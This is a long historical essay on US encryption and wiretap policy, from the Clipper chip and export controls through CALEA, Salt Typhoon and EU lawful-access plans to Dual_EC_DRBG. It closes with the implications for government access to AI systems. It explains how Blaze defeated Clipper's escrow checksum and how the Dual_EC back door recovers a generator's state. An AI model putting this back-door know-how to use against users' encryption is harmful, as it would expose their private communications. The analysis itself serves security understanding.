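By the early 1990s the police were worried too. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a federal standard from the 1970s with a 56-bit key. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011), who was a young researcher at AT&T's laboratories at the time, recalls that officials feared criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. The NSA therefore hurriedly designed an alternative, and the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it. In return, the government agreed to buy a large number of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each.

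The White House announced this alternative, the Clipper chip, in April 1993. The FBI and the Justice Department wanted it in order to preserve wiretapping, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made it a voluntary federal standard. But the FBI's 1993 briefing paper *Encryption: The Threat, Applications and Potential Solutions*, which campaigners later obtained through a freedom of information request, advised that technical solutions would work only if every encryption product contained them, and that this would require legislation.

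Clipper relied on key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the keys so that the government can obtain them. It worked as follows:

1. Each chip left the factory with a serial number and its own secret unit key. The government split the unit key into two shares and gave them to two separate federal agencies. One share alone revealed nothing. If a key begins 1011 and the first share is the random string 0110, the second is 1101, and an official can recover the key only by comparing the shares digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match.
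2. When two people made a call, their devices agreed on a fresh 80-bit session key and used it to encrypt the conversation with Skipjack, a secret cipher designed by the NSA.
3. The sending chip also transmitted a 128-bit block called the law enforcement access field. It contained the chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits), which is a short number for detecting errors. The chip encrypted the whole block with a "family key" common to all such chips.
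4. The receiving chip examined the checksum and refused to decrypt the call if it was wrong.
5. Police with a wiretap order recorded both the call and the access field. They opened the field with the family key, read the serial number and took it to the two agencies. With the two shares they could rebuild the unit key, decrypt the session key and listen to the call.

Blaze found the weakness in step 4. The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not verify that the access field really contained the session key. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, which has just 65,536 possible values. A cheater could feed random blocks into a chip until it accepted one, which would take about 65,536 attempts on average. Skipjack would then fully protect the call, but the police would find nothing usable in the access field. Blaze tested this on a card that the NSA had given him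 to experiment with.

The New York Times reported Blaze's finding on its front page in 1994. NIST (1994) replied that the system still met its basic purpose, and that no other available technology combined strong security with lawful wiretaps. The reply was partly fair, because a careful criminal never needed Blaze's technique and could encrypt his words with another cipher before they reached the chip. But that had been an objection to Clipper from the beginning, since the people the police most wanted to hear had the best reason to avoid it.

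Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened Clipper's end but did not cause it, and the market evidence supports him. AT&T was the only company to build a full product around Clipper. The system required a special chip just when ordinary software was making encryption almost free, and customers had to trust a secret cipher and a government database of keys that any foreign spy would want to steal. Foreign buyers had even less reason to pay for a telephone whose keys were held by the US government. The government tried again with variants it called "key recovery", some of which let private firms hold the keys, but these met similar resistance.

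### Encryption as a munition

The government's strongest means of pressure was export law. Americans could make and use any cipher at home, but the export rules listed encryption devices and software alongside weapons, and a company that wanted to sell them abroad needed a licence from the State Department. The NSA advised on the applications. In 1992 the software industry obtained a quick approval process for exporting mass-market products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In 1995 a French researcher with about 120 workstations took eight days to find the 40-bit key protecting a session of Netscape's web browser.

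Under the export rules, a company could maintain a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, or avoid maintaining two versions by selling the weak one everywhere. The rules therefore also reduced security inside the United States, where no law restricted encryption. By 1997 the NSA and the FBI were openly defending export limits against opposition from Microsoft and other companies, as Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997) describes. The industry had made the dispute public, so the NSA, which had once avoided all publicity, had to explain its position.

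The rules also applied to individuals. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish a cipher he called Snuffle, and officials said he did. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code, the text of a program as people write it, is a form of speech, and that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, meaning that he had to get official permission before speaking. The Justice Department's own lawyers had reached a similar conclusion in 1978. A federal judge in San Francisco agreed with him in 1996, and a federal appeals court upheld her ruling by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. United States* in May 1999. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion over licences and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

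Bernstein's victory was incomplete. The appeals court withdrew the judgment that September so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. The suit ended in 2003 without a final ruling. In 1996, another judge had ruled for the government against the engineer Philip Karn. The State Department had let Karn export a book with cipher code printed in it, but not a disk containing the same code.

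Congress had meanwhile commissioned an independent study from the National Research Council, published as *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Kenneth Dam, a former deputy secretary of state, led the committee of 16. Thirteen members received security clearances and heard secret briefings, so officials could not easily dismiss their conclusions as uninformed. The committee found that the country could debate encryption policy without classified information, and that the benefits of wider use of encryption outweighed the harm. It opposed any ban on encryption within the United States and recommended making products with 56-bit DES easy to export, but it did not want to abolish export controls. It also proposed that the government try escrow on its own communications before promoting it to others, and that it help police and intelligence agencies develop new technical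 skills.

That November, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient export regime and allowed exports of 56-bit products if the companies promised to develop key recovery. The same order gave the Justice Department, which oversees the FBI, a say in export decisions. In 1998 the administration dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products, and in September 1999 it announced a much larger change. Under the January 2000 rules, companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review, except to a few countries such as Iran and Cuba. Programmers could post publicly available source code if they notified the government.

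### Why the agencies lost

The NSA failed to control academic cryptography largely because researchers published their work. Once thousands of people had the RSA report, a secrecy order on a single device could achieve little. Although the main ideas were public by 1977, export controls lasted for more than twenty years afterwards and slowed the spread of encryption to browsers and telephones.

The courts probably mattered less than the fame of the Bernstein case suggests. The White House announced its new policy four months after the appeals court's judgment, and the policy was especially lenient on source code, which fits the idea that officials wanted to avoid another defeat. But the judgment covered source code, while companies mostly sold finished programs that customers could run but not read. Fear of losing in court cannot easily explain why the government relaxed export controls on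 those programs too.

The companies' commercial interest fits the timing better. In 1978 American exports of cryptographic devices came to only $800,000, according to the House Committee on Government Operations, and no large industry had a reason to fight the NSA over them. By the late 1990s software companies wanted to sell browsers, email programs and banking systems worldwide. In 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives sponsored a bill to lift most export limits, so the administration could either change the rules on its own terms or risk having Congress change them. The FBI had tried to turn an earlier version of the bill into a law requiring access to encrypted data within the United States. The House Intelligence Committee agreed, but the Commerce Committee rejected a similar amendment by 35 votes to 16.

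Foreign competition strengthened the industry's case, because export controls achieve much less if buyers can get the same product elsewhere. In a 1999 survey, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Many of these products had few users, however, and American companies had an obvious interest in stressing the competition. The United States had also persuaded its main trading partners in December 1998 to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, so the pressure from abroad was weaker than the companies claimed. But it was still real, and in 2000 a Belgian design won NIST's open competition to replace DES.

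Divisions within government mattered throughout the disputes. In the 1970s, the National Science Foundation and Justice Department lawyers resisted the NSA's claims, and the NSA's own directorates disagreed about Nicolai's scrambler. Twenty years later, the NSA and the FBI were divided. Landau (2015), in *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure*, dates the NSA's support for looser export controls to the late 1990s, although the agency had publicly defended the limits as recently as 1997. The NSA probably changed its position because the government increasingly relied on commercial products and needed them to be secure. The FBI, which had no comparable duty to protect communications, kept asking for access.

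No single cause explains all three outcomes, but commercial interest combined with this division in government best explains the end of the export controls. The agencies did not simply lose, since, as Dür warns, a group can miss its goal and still prevent something worse. The export rules discouraged strong encryption while engineers were building the foundations of the web, and Blaze believes that people have been living with the consequences ever since.

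### What the agencies lost and how they adapted

The FBI argued that encryption would deprive investigators of evidence. A wiretap order is useless if the police hear only noise, and a search warrant is of little use if a suspect's files are unreadable. The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told Congress about Ramzi Yousef, who had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 and kept details of a plot against American airliners in encrypted files on a laptop. Investigators managed to read those files, but Freeh worried that they would fail against stronger ciphers, perhaps when lives depended on it. The argument deserves weight, even though the FBI was predicting future losses and could point to few past ones.

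For a decade after the export rules changed, those losses were hard to find in the official figures. Blaze notes that American courts authorised 3,194 wiretaps in 2010. Police came across encryption in six of them, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. These figures show that the disaster forecast in the 1990s did not happen when predicted. But they leave out wiretaps that police did not bother to request, locked devices and all foreign intelligence. They also predate the messaging apps that now encrypt conversations by default, so they cannot settle the present argument.

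Blaze attributes this mainly to investigators changing their methods. Encryption protects a message while it travels, but the readable text or the key usually exists somewhere on a computer, where investigators can obtain it with a warrant or covertly. This takes more effort for each suspect, which makes mass surveillance harder but leaves targeted surveillance possible. The FBI also secured a 1994 law requiring telephone companies to keep their networks open to wiretaps. When the White House loosened export controls in 1999, it also proposed a bill to give the FBI $80 million over four years for a technical centre to help police deal with encryption. The National Research Council had recommended this kind of help, but Congress did not pass the bill.

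The NSA turned to research funding and technical standards, according to Stanford Magazine. According to the declassified history, Inman got the Office of Naval Research, a large military funder of science, to commit to coordinating its grants with the agency. Standards offered even more influence, because companies tend to build what the official standard describes. The NSA had learned this with DES in the 1970s. It had tried to persuade IBM, which designed the cipher, to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two settled on 56. In 1979 Inman publicly called the charge that the agency had weakened the standard "totally false". A Senate committee had found that the NSA did not tamper with the cipher's design, which may be true, but a shorter key makes any cipher easier to break. The agency later used standards again, weakening one for generating random numbers.

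Inman told Stanford Magazine that the damage to foreign intelligence collection was smaller than he had feared. Good ciphers became available, but for years hardly anyone outside governments wanted them, and many of those who used them made mistakes that left their messages readable. By 2014 he was more worried about foreign theft of American secrets, such as the designs for the F-35 fighter. He said that if he had to decide again, he would ask how quickly the researchers could make their ciphers available to protect companies and the government.

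## The wiretap law of 1994 and its later extensions

The FBI had more success with telephone companies than with the makers of encryption. In October 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can tap them. Wiretapping under legal authority, with the company's technical help, is called lawful interception.

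American police could get wiretap orders from 1968, but at first no statute required telephone companies to help them. One company refused, and a federal appeals court sided with it in 1970. Two months later, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994), Congress required companies to give whatever technical help an order called for, at the government's expense. No court ever decided whether companies also had to design their networks to make taps possible. For years this hardly mattered, because an investigator could clip a listening device to a pair of copper wires, and the Bell companies ran most of the network. By 1990, fibre-optic cables carried many calls mixed together, mobile phones were spreading, and police had to deal with many companies because Bell had been broken up.

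### The FBI's proposal of 1992

In early 1992 the FBI and the Justice Department asked Congress to ensure that no new technology would interfere with wiretaps. Their plan covered every provider of "electronic communications services" and every organisation with its own switchboard. Customers would pay for the changes through higher rates. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, would run the scheme, and the Attorney General could have the commission meet in private.

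In *Reach Out and Tap Someone?*, an editorial for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a group that defends civil liberties online, Godwin (1992) suspected that the government was really worried about encryption. He argued that once telephone companies had paid for tapping equipment, the FBI could ask Congress to protect the investment by keeping the calls readable. He was at least partly right, because declassified documents show that by 1991 officials already saw a wiretap law as a "beachhead" for a later "encryption fix", according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *1994* (2005).

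A coalition of civil liberties groups and telephone and computer companies analysed a later version of the plan, and Leahy (1992) put the analysis on the Senate's record that September in *Administration's Digital Telephony Proposal*. The coalition thought the bill could cover email systems, office networks, hobbyists' bulletin boards and cash machines, with penalties of $10,000 a day. It accepted that the FBI was entitled to help with its wiretaps, but doubted that the need justified the cost. Courts had authorised only 856 wiretaps in 1991. Including the far more common orders that reveal only the numbers a telephone dials, the coalition put the national total below 7,000, on a network of more than 138 million lines. It also warned that criminals might discover the "back doors" and use them.

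Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO, 1992), also criticised the FBI, finding that it had not fully analysed the technical alternatives and could not say what the changes would cost or who would pay. The draft bill that the FBI (1992) circulated in May left the sponsor's name blank, and no member of Congress came forward to sponsor it. In early 1994 the law firm Venable (1994) reported that FBI lawyers had drafted a bill and the administration had sent it to Congress, but that nobody had yet introduced it.

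### How many wiretaps had failed

The FBI's evidence was thin at first. According to Godwin, its director, William Sessions, told Congress in 1992 that the bureau had not yet failed to carry out a wiretap. His successor, Louis Freeh, presented 91 cases at a hearing in March 1994, taken from an informal survey of federal, state and local police. About a third involved mobile networks, and almost as many involved features such as call forwarding and speed dialling. When sceptics remained unconvinced, the FBI went back to the police forces and in April presented 183 cases, including the original 91. It gave Congress the details on the understanding that they would stay secret, so the public saw only a summary.

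In 54 of the 183 cases, a mobile network had too few ports, the connection points police use to listen in. In another 33, police could hear a call but could not get the dialled digits at the same time.

Roy Neel, who spoke for the telephone companies, said in March that he knew of only "a handful of instances" of difficulty. *Wiretapping and the Digital Telephony Bill* (Cohen, 1994), a student paper written at MIT, also cites internal documents that campaigners had obtained through a lawsuit. According to the campaigners, FBI field offices had told headquarters that they were having no trouble with electronic surveillance, but this evidence is second-hand and comes from opponents of the bill. By August, Neel conceded that new services would probably defeat wiretaps "in a number of cases". The GAO, which had interviewed telephone companies and equipment makers as well as the FBI, also concluded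 that the obstacles were real. Its conclusion is the strongest evidence here because it had openly criticised the FBI's preparatory work.

The problem was real but small. In *CALEA Implementation*, Dempsey (1997), who had worked on the bill as a lawyer for a House subcommittee, noted that the 183 cases were equal to less than 1 per cent of the tens of thousands of surveillances that police carried out in the same period. The FBI answered such comparisons by saying that police did not bother to request taps they expected to fail. Nobody could check this, but failures were likely to increase anyway as new equipment spread. Dempsey agreed that the cases justified a law. But the most common complaint, the shortage of ports, called for more equipment rather than power over network design.

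### Freeh's campaign and the bargain

Freeh made the bill one of his highest priorities. He testified at many hearings and met with members of Congress in person, according to an EFF summary posted to the Cypherpunks mailing list (1994). MIT OpenCourseWare credits this lobbying with winning support that earlier versions had lacked. The bill had also become much narrower, so it is hard to tell how much of the new support came from the lobbying.

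The FBI's wiretap bill had two unlikely sponsors in August 1994. Senator Patrick Leahy had said in 1992 that he would not force American businesses to make their computer systems vulnerable. Representative Don Edwards, a former FBI agent, chaired the House subcommittee on civil and constitutional rights. Their bill required only telephone companies and similar carriers to design their systems to allow wiretaps. The House Judiciary Committee wrote that covering every business and institution in the country had been impractical, and that no law enforcement need justified it.

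Civil liberties groups split over the bill. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) opposed it to the end. EFF thought it unnecessary but negotiated, and its policy director, Jerry Berman, said afterwards that they had "carved cyberspace out of this legislation". The negotiators also obtained a rule that police need a court order, rather than a subpoena, to see whom somebody emails. EFF (1994) also valued the government's duty to pay the companies, because it would act as a check on surveillance.

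Telephone companies wanted money, time and a guarantee that future rivals would carry the same burden. The bill therefore allowed the FCC to add any service that replaced a substantial portion of local telephone service. Cohen cites a report in the newsletter CyberWire Dispatch that the telephone companies had insisted on this clause. Eleven years later, the FCC used it to bring the internet under the law.

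Freeh called the result a "remarkable compromise". Its scope had moved steadily away from what the FBI wanted, but the bureau had won the principle that companies must design their systems to allow wiretaps. The FBI had asked for this in 1992 without requesting any money, and the funds Congress later promised were for the companies. This fits the prediction that agencies seek access even when it doesn't increase their budgets.

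### What Congress granted

U.S. Congress' *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994) gave carriers four years to comply. With a court order or other legal authority in hand, the police can expect a carrier to be able to:

1. isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them, without picking up anybody else's;
2. isolate the "call-identifying information" that is reasonably available, meaning the dialling or signalling information that shows where a communication comes from and where it goes;
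3. deliver both in a form that the government can transmit to a place away from the carrier's premises;
4. do all this without disturbing the service, while protecting the privacy and security of everybody else's communications.

Police may not use an order for dialled numbers alone to find out where a subscriber is, except to the extent that the telephone number itself shows it. The committee meant the duties to be "both a floor and a ceiling", because Freeh had testified that he wanted no more access than police already had.

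The police may not dictate the design of a network or forbid a new feature. Standards bodies in the telephone industry write the technical specifications after consulting the Attorney General, and a carrier that follows a published standard automatically complies with the law. Anyone who finds a standard deficient, whether a police force or a privacy group, can petition the FCC to set a different one, and the FCC must consider cost and privacy as well as the needs of the police.

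The duties do not apply to private networks or to "information services", which include email, online publishing and electronic messaging. The committee named internet service providers among the exempt companies. It pointed out that police could still tap these services with a court order, and that their owners had to cooperate but did not have to design their systems to accommodate wiretaps.

The Act requires a carrier to decrypt a customer's messages only if the carrier supplied the encryption and holds the information needed to undo it. The committee added that a carrier could offer encryption to which it kept no key. The Act therefore did not address the Clipper chip dispute or advance the FBI's "encryption fix".

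Congress authorised $500 million for the fiscal years 1995 to 1998 but did not appropriate any of it until 1996. The Attorney General could use the money to pay for changes to equipment installed by 1 January 1995. If the government did not pay, the old equipment counted as compliant until the carrier replaced or significantly upgraded it. For newer equipment, the carrier generally had to pay unless the FCC found that compliance was not "reasonably achievable". In that case, too, the equipment counted as compliant if the government did not pay.

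### The FBI's longer list

The FBI had to tell carriers how many lines it might want to monitor at once. Its first notice, in October 1995, seemed to require enough capacity to monitor up to 1 per cent of customer lines in major cities. In a city with a million lines, that would be 10,000 simultaneous surveillances, about as many as police in the whole country had obtained orders for during 1992. EPIC's *FBI Report on Wiretap Capacity* (1996) records critics' complaints that they could not judge the figure because the FBI had published no supporting data. The bureau later produced a 13-page explanation of its method, withdrew the notice and published a lower estimate based on past surveillance. The episode fits the prediction that agencies resist outside measurement, though the FBI gave way within months.

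The dispute over technical standards lasted longer. The FBI wanted carriers to provide several capabilities, known in the trade as the "punch list", that the industry's draft standard left out. With these, police could keep listening to a conference call after the person named in the court order had hung up. They would also learn when someone joined a call or was put on hold, and receive any digits a caller pressed after the call connected. Such digits may route a call through a calling-card service, but they may also be a bank account number or a password.

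In March 1994 Freeh told Congress that he had "no intent whatsoever" to obtain anything that could be called tracking information. The FBI later asked for the location of a mobile phone at the start and end of each call, and the industry included this in its standard while denying that the Act required it. Dempsey concluded that the FBI was enforcing the law it had wanted rather than the one Congress had passed. In their *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (1998), EPIC, EFF and the ACLU, which had split over the bill, jointly appealed to the FCC to protect privacy.

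In 1999 the FCC adopted the industry standard, including its mobile location requirement, and six of the nine items on the FBI's list. A federal appeals court in Washington reviewed the order in *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* in August 2000. It upheld the location requirement because the FCC had limited it to the antenna handling the call. It also accepted a rule on data sent in packets, the small blocks into which digital networks divide a message. But it struck down four of the six items from the FBI's list, because the FCC had not explained how they counted as call-identifying information and had not seriously examined their cost or their effect on privacy. In 2002 the FCC gave a fuller explanation and required all four again.

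### From telephones to the internet

In March 2004 the FBI, the Justice Department and the Drug Enforcement Administration petitioned the FCC to name further services that CALEA should cover. The Congressional Research Service (2004) reports that the FCC issued tentative conclusions and a proposed rule that August. In 2005 the FCC extended the Act to companies that provide broadband internet access over their own lines and to internet telephone services that can exchange calls with the ordinary telephone network.

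The extension of the wiretap law to internet telephony is good evidence of police influence, because the FCC's earlier preference is on record. *Managing Uncertainty* (Hung, 2008) found that the commission had deliberately left internet telephony unregulated so that the technology could mature, until pressure from law enforcement and other outside interests forced it to act. The FCC moved the rule towards the agencies' request soon after they made it, against its own preference. Others also wanted internet telephony regulated, for instance so that callers could reach the emergency services, but that does not explain a duty to build in wiretaps.

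The FCC relied on the clause about replacements for local telephone service. It reasoned that broadband had replaced the telephone line people used to dial in to the internet. It treated the connection as covered and services that run over it, such as email, as exempt. The 1994 record gives this argument some support. The House committee had expected police to intercept internet traffic at the carrier that connected the customer, which in 1994 was a telephone company. Without the FCC's reading, police would have lost that access when customers moved to cable, for no reason that Congress had considered.

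The same record contains strong evidence against the FCC. The committee had written that the bill imposed no design requirements on the internet. It had also said that the replacement clause covered a service that replaced local telephone service for a substantial portion of the public in a state. The FCC instead asked whether a service replaced a substantial part of what a telephone line did for an individual customer, a test that even a small, new company could meet.

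Universities challenged the order because they feared the cost of rebuilding their networks. The appeals court upheld it by two votes to one in *American Council on Education v. FCC* in June 2006. The majority found the FCC's reading reasonable and deferred to it. Judge Harry Edwards dissented because he thought the exemption for information services plainly covered broadband. The Supreme Court ended this kind of deference to regulators in 2024, so an agency that tried a similar extension today would have to persuade judges that its reading was the best one.

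| Capability or service | Congress, 1994 | FCC | Appeals court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna location at the start and end of a mobile call | No location from a numbers-only order, beyond what the number shows | Required in 1999 | Upheld in 2000 |
| Digits pressed after connection, and three other signalling items | Not mentioned | Required in 1999 and again in 2002 | First order struck down in 2000 |
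| Broadband access | Information services exempt, but FCC may add replacements for local telephone service | Added in 2005 | Upheld in 2006 |
| Internet calls linked to the telephone network | As for broadband | Added in 2005 | Upheld in 2006 |
| Email and messaging | Exempt | Still exempt | No ruling |

The FBI most wanted to change the last row. In 2010 the Obama administration began preparing a bill to require messaging and social networking companies to be able to carry out wiretap orders, including on encrypted services. An article on Common Dreams (2010) objected that criminals could get strong encryption from Germany, Finland or Israel, and that the government itself used the commercial products it wanted to weaken. A 2013 version would have fined companies that failed to comply. The administration never sent a bill to Congress, and in 2015 it decided not to seek one. By then the companies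 it would have covered were much richer and more popular than the telephone carriers of 1994, and the old Act did not allow the FCC to impose the requirement itself.

### The Salt Typhoon intrusions

The coalition's 1992 warning about back doors first came true abroad. In 2004 and 2005 unknown intruders turned on the interception software in the switches of Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's.

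In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese hackers, a group Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into several American telecommunications companies and might have reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed much of this in a joint statement that November. They said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information that American law enforcement had requested under court orders. By the end of the year the White House had counted nine affected companies.

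The third finding matters most for CALEA, because a foreign service that knows whom the FBI is watching can warn its own spies. But the statement did not say that the hackers had got in through the interception systems, or that they had started wiretaps of their own. An August 2025 technical advisory from American and allied agencies describes entry through known flaws in routers and other network equipment. The public record therefore shows that intruders obtained material connected with lawful interception, but not that they got in because of CALEA. They would have found call records worth stealing even without the law.

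The Act's security duty, in section 105, requires carriers to ensure that nobody can activate an interception in their switching premises without both legal authority and the action of one of the carrier's own employees. The committee mainly wanted to stop police from switching on taps remotely. A related section of the U.S. Code requires the FCC to make carriers adopt policies against unauthorised interception and keep records. In January 2025, days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that section 105 obliges carriers to secure their networks in general against unlawful access and interception. It also proposed that they certify a security plan every year.

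A new majority at the FCC withdrew both by two votes to one in November 2025. It held that the ruling had misread the Act, and pointed to security measures that carriers had voluntarily agreed to take. This reading is defensible, because section 105 concerns the activation of interceptions, and an obligation to secure whole networks goes well beyond that. Yet the FCC had stretched the same Act at least as far in 2005, when police wanted more access. The Justice Department and the FBI had petitioned for that extension and had every reason to defend it, while the security ruling had no comparable sponsor.

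### Police access to data in the European Union

The EU is considering duties similar to CALEA's for a much wider range of services. In 2023 the Commission and the member states set up a group of experts on police access to data, mostly officials from interior and justice ministries and police agencies. Its 42 recommendations of 2024 included "lawful access by design", which would have companies plan for police access when developing products. In June 2025 the Commission published a roadmap on the retention of communications data, lawful interception and encryption. It scheduled a technology roadmap on encryption for 2026 and measures on cross-border interception for 2027, and it wants Europol to have better decryption tools from 2030. Data retention is the most legally delicate part, because the EU's Court of Justice struck down an earlier law on it in 2014. A separate regulation, adopted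 in 2023 and applicable from August 2026, lets authorities in one member state order a service provider in another to hand over stored data. Unlike "lawful access by design", it does not affect how companies build their products.

### Mandated access to AI systems

CALEA does not oblige AI companies to make their chatbots easy to tap. The Act exempts information services, which it defines as capabilities for, among other things, "generating" or "processing" information via telecommunications, and an internet chatbot closely fits this definition. Police can demand stored conversations under other laws, and a company must cooperate with a valid order, but requiring companies to design chatbots for live interception would almost certainly need a new statute.

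CALEA's record is a weak guide to the voluntary early access to frontier models under the order of June 2026. It is a better guide to any permanent channel into a company's systems, whether for reading users' conversations or for inspecting models after release. Anyone who breaks into the company will look for that channel and for the records of how the government has used it. Congress included a safeguard against police misuse in the 1994 Act, but three decades later regulators still disagreed about whether carriers had to keep anyone else out.

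The scope of a mandate also depends on who can change its definitions. In 1994 Congress exempted the internet but let the FCC cover replacements for the telephone, and eleven years later the FCC brought broadband under the Act without another vote in Congress. The NSA director's power to decide which models count as "covered" is broader in one respect, because the benchmark is kept secret from the companies and the public. If Congress ever made access compulsory and kept the same definition, an intelligence agency could widen the duty by changing that benchmark.

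## How an intelligence agency shaped a technical standard, and who writes AI security standards now

Congress voted openly in 1994 to give police access to telephone networks. A technical standard can give an agency access with less public notice, because few of the engineers who follow it check the mathematics. The best-documented case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that the NSA designed and brought into American and international standards between 2005 and 2007. It almost certainly contained a back door that let anyone who knew a secret number get around encryption that relied on the method.

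### What the generator does

Encryption depends on keys that nobody can guess. A computer collects a little true randomness from unpredictable physical events inside it, and a pseudorandom number generator uses this to produce as many numbers as its programs need. The generator keeps a secret number called its internal state and updates it after each output. Some outputs become secret keys, while others are sent unencrypted, for instance when a browser and a website set up an encrypted connection. Anyone who can work out the internal state from one of these unencrypted numbers can compute the keys that follow without breaking the cipher.

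Dual_EC works with points on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points a computer can add together. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times. This is quick, but no known computer can reverse it for the curves in the standard, so someone who sees the points Q and sQ cannot find the number s.

The standard specifies two public points, P and Q. Let s be the current state, and let x(A) be the horizontal coordinate of a point A. In each round the generator computes:

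- the output, r = x(sQ), without its first 16 bits;
- the next state, s′ = x(sP).

Some number d always links the two points, so that P = dQ. Ordinary users cannot find it. Someone who knows d can proceed as follows:

1. Take one output and try all 65,536 possible values of the missing 16 bits. About half of them give a point on the curve, and one of these points is sQ.
2. Multiply that point by d. The result is d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.
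3. Take the horizontal coordinate of sP, which is the next state, s′.
4. Run the generator forward from there, and drop any wrong guesses when their predictions fail to match the next few bits of output.

Ordinary numbers show why this works. Let Q = 5 and d = 3, so P = 15. If the secret state s is 7, an observer sees 7 × 5 = 35. Multiplying by 3 gives 105, which is 7 × 15, so the observer has obtained sP without learning s. Anybody could find d here by dividing 15 by 5, but nobody can divide like this on the curve, so in practice only someone who chose the points with d in mind would know it. A designer can rule this out by using a scrambling function to compute Q from a published starting value, so that even the designer doesn't know d.

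The attack also works on real products. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) describe in *Dual EC* how they and other researchers replaced the points in several commercial software libraries with points whose d they knew. (Bernstein is the former student who had sued over the export rules.) Using a small research cluster, they recovered the state from one version of RSA Security's library in under three seconds and from another in about an hour.

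### From the NSA to three standards bodies

X9, a banking standards committee accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), began work on a standard for generating random numbers in about 1998. John Kelsey, a cryptographer at NIST, joined in 2003. According to his *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, the project became mainly an effort by NIST and the NSA, and the points P and Q ultimately came from Dual_EC's designers at the NSA. X9 charges for membership and for its documents, so few academics saw the drafts.

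The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was writing its own standard at the time, and its draft did not include Dual_EC. In 2003, 19 of the 24 voting countries approved the draft. The United States objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement based on the X9 draft, which included Dual_EC and the NSA's points. Two years later, ISO adopted a standard that included Dual_EC.

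In October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson answered that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. Whoever held that private key could calculate d. He added that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea of generating Q more safely and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he "didn't catch why this was significant then."

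By January 2005 two cryptographers at the Canadian company Certicom had discovered the possible back door, and the company applied for a patent on ways to use it and to avoid it. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft raised the problem with X9 the same year. The NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that it wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for government certification. NIST published its version of the standard in June 2006, with Dual_EC as one of four approved generators. An appendix explained how to generate other points, but NIST recommended against doing so, and only products that used the NSA's points could be certified.

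In August 2007 Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow made the problem public in a short conference talk, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They said that the generator's security depended on nobody knowing the link between P and Q, and that they could not tell whether the designer knew it. They expressly did not accuse NIST of planting a back door. After the security writer Bruce Schneier took up the warning, NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and it kept the algorithm.

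On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported that documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. By then dozens of commercial software libraries contained Dual_EC. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC the default generator in its widely used library. RSA denied ever making a contract with the intention of weakening its products. NIST advised against Dual_EC within days of the first reports, dropped it from a draft in April 2014 and published the final revision in June 2015, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*.

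### How strong the evidence for a back door is

Documents and the accounts of people involved establish that the NSA designed Dual_EC, supplied its points and discouraged discussion of a safer way to generate them. The mathematics shows that a back door was possible using d, a secret number that relates the points. But nobody outside the NSA has seen d, so the claim that the agency knew and used it is an inference.

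Several details support the inference. In 2006 researchers in Norway and the Netherlands found that Dual_EC's output was measurably uneven, a serious fault in a random number generator. Discarding more bits of each output would have reduced the unevenness and closed the back door, but the NSA said this was unnecessary. In March 2007 NIST changed the algorithm to update its state once more after each request, officially to protect earlier numbers if somebody stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that the extra update also made the back door work in cases where the 2006 version had blocked it, and that a simpler change would have given the same protection.

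Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive branch, gave an innocent explanation in 2014. He said the agency wanted to use the generator itself, expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and had been happy for others to use their own points. This is hard to reconcile with the payment that Reuters reported. A company has little reason to make a slow generator its default, and on his account the NSA would have had little reason to pay one to do so.

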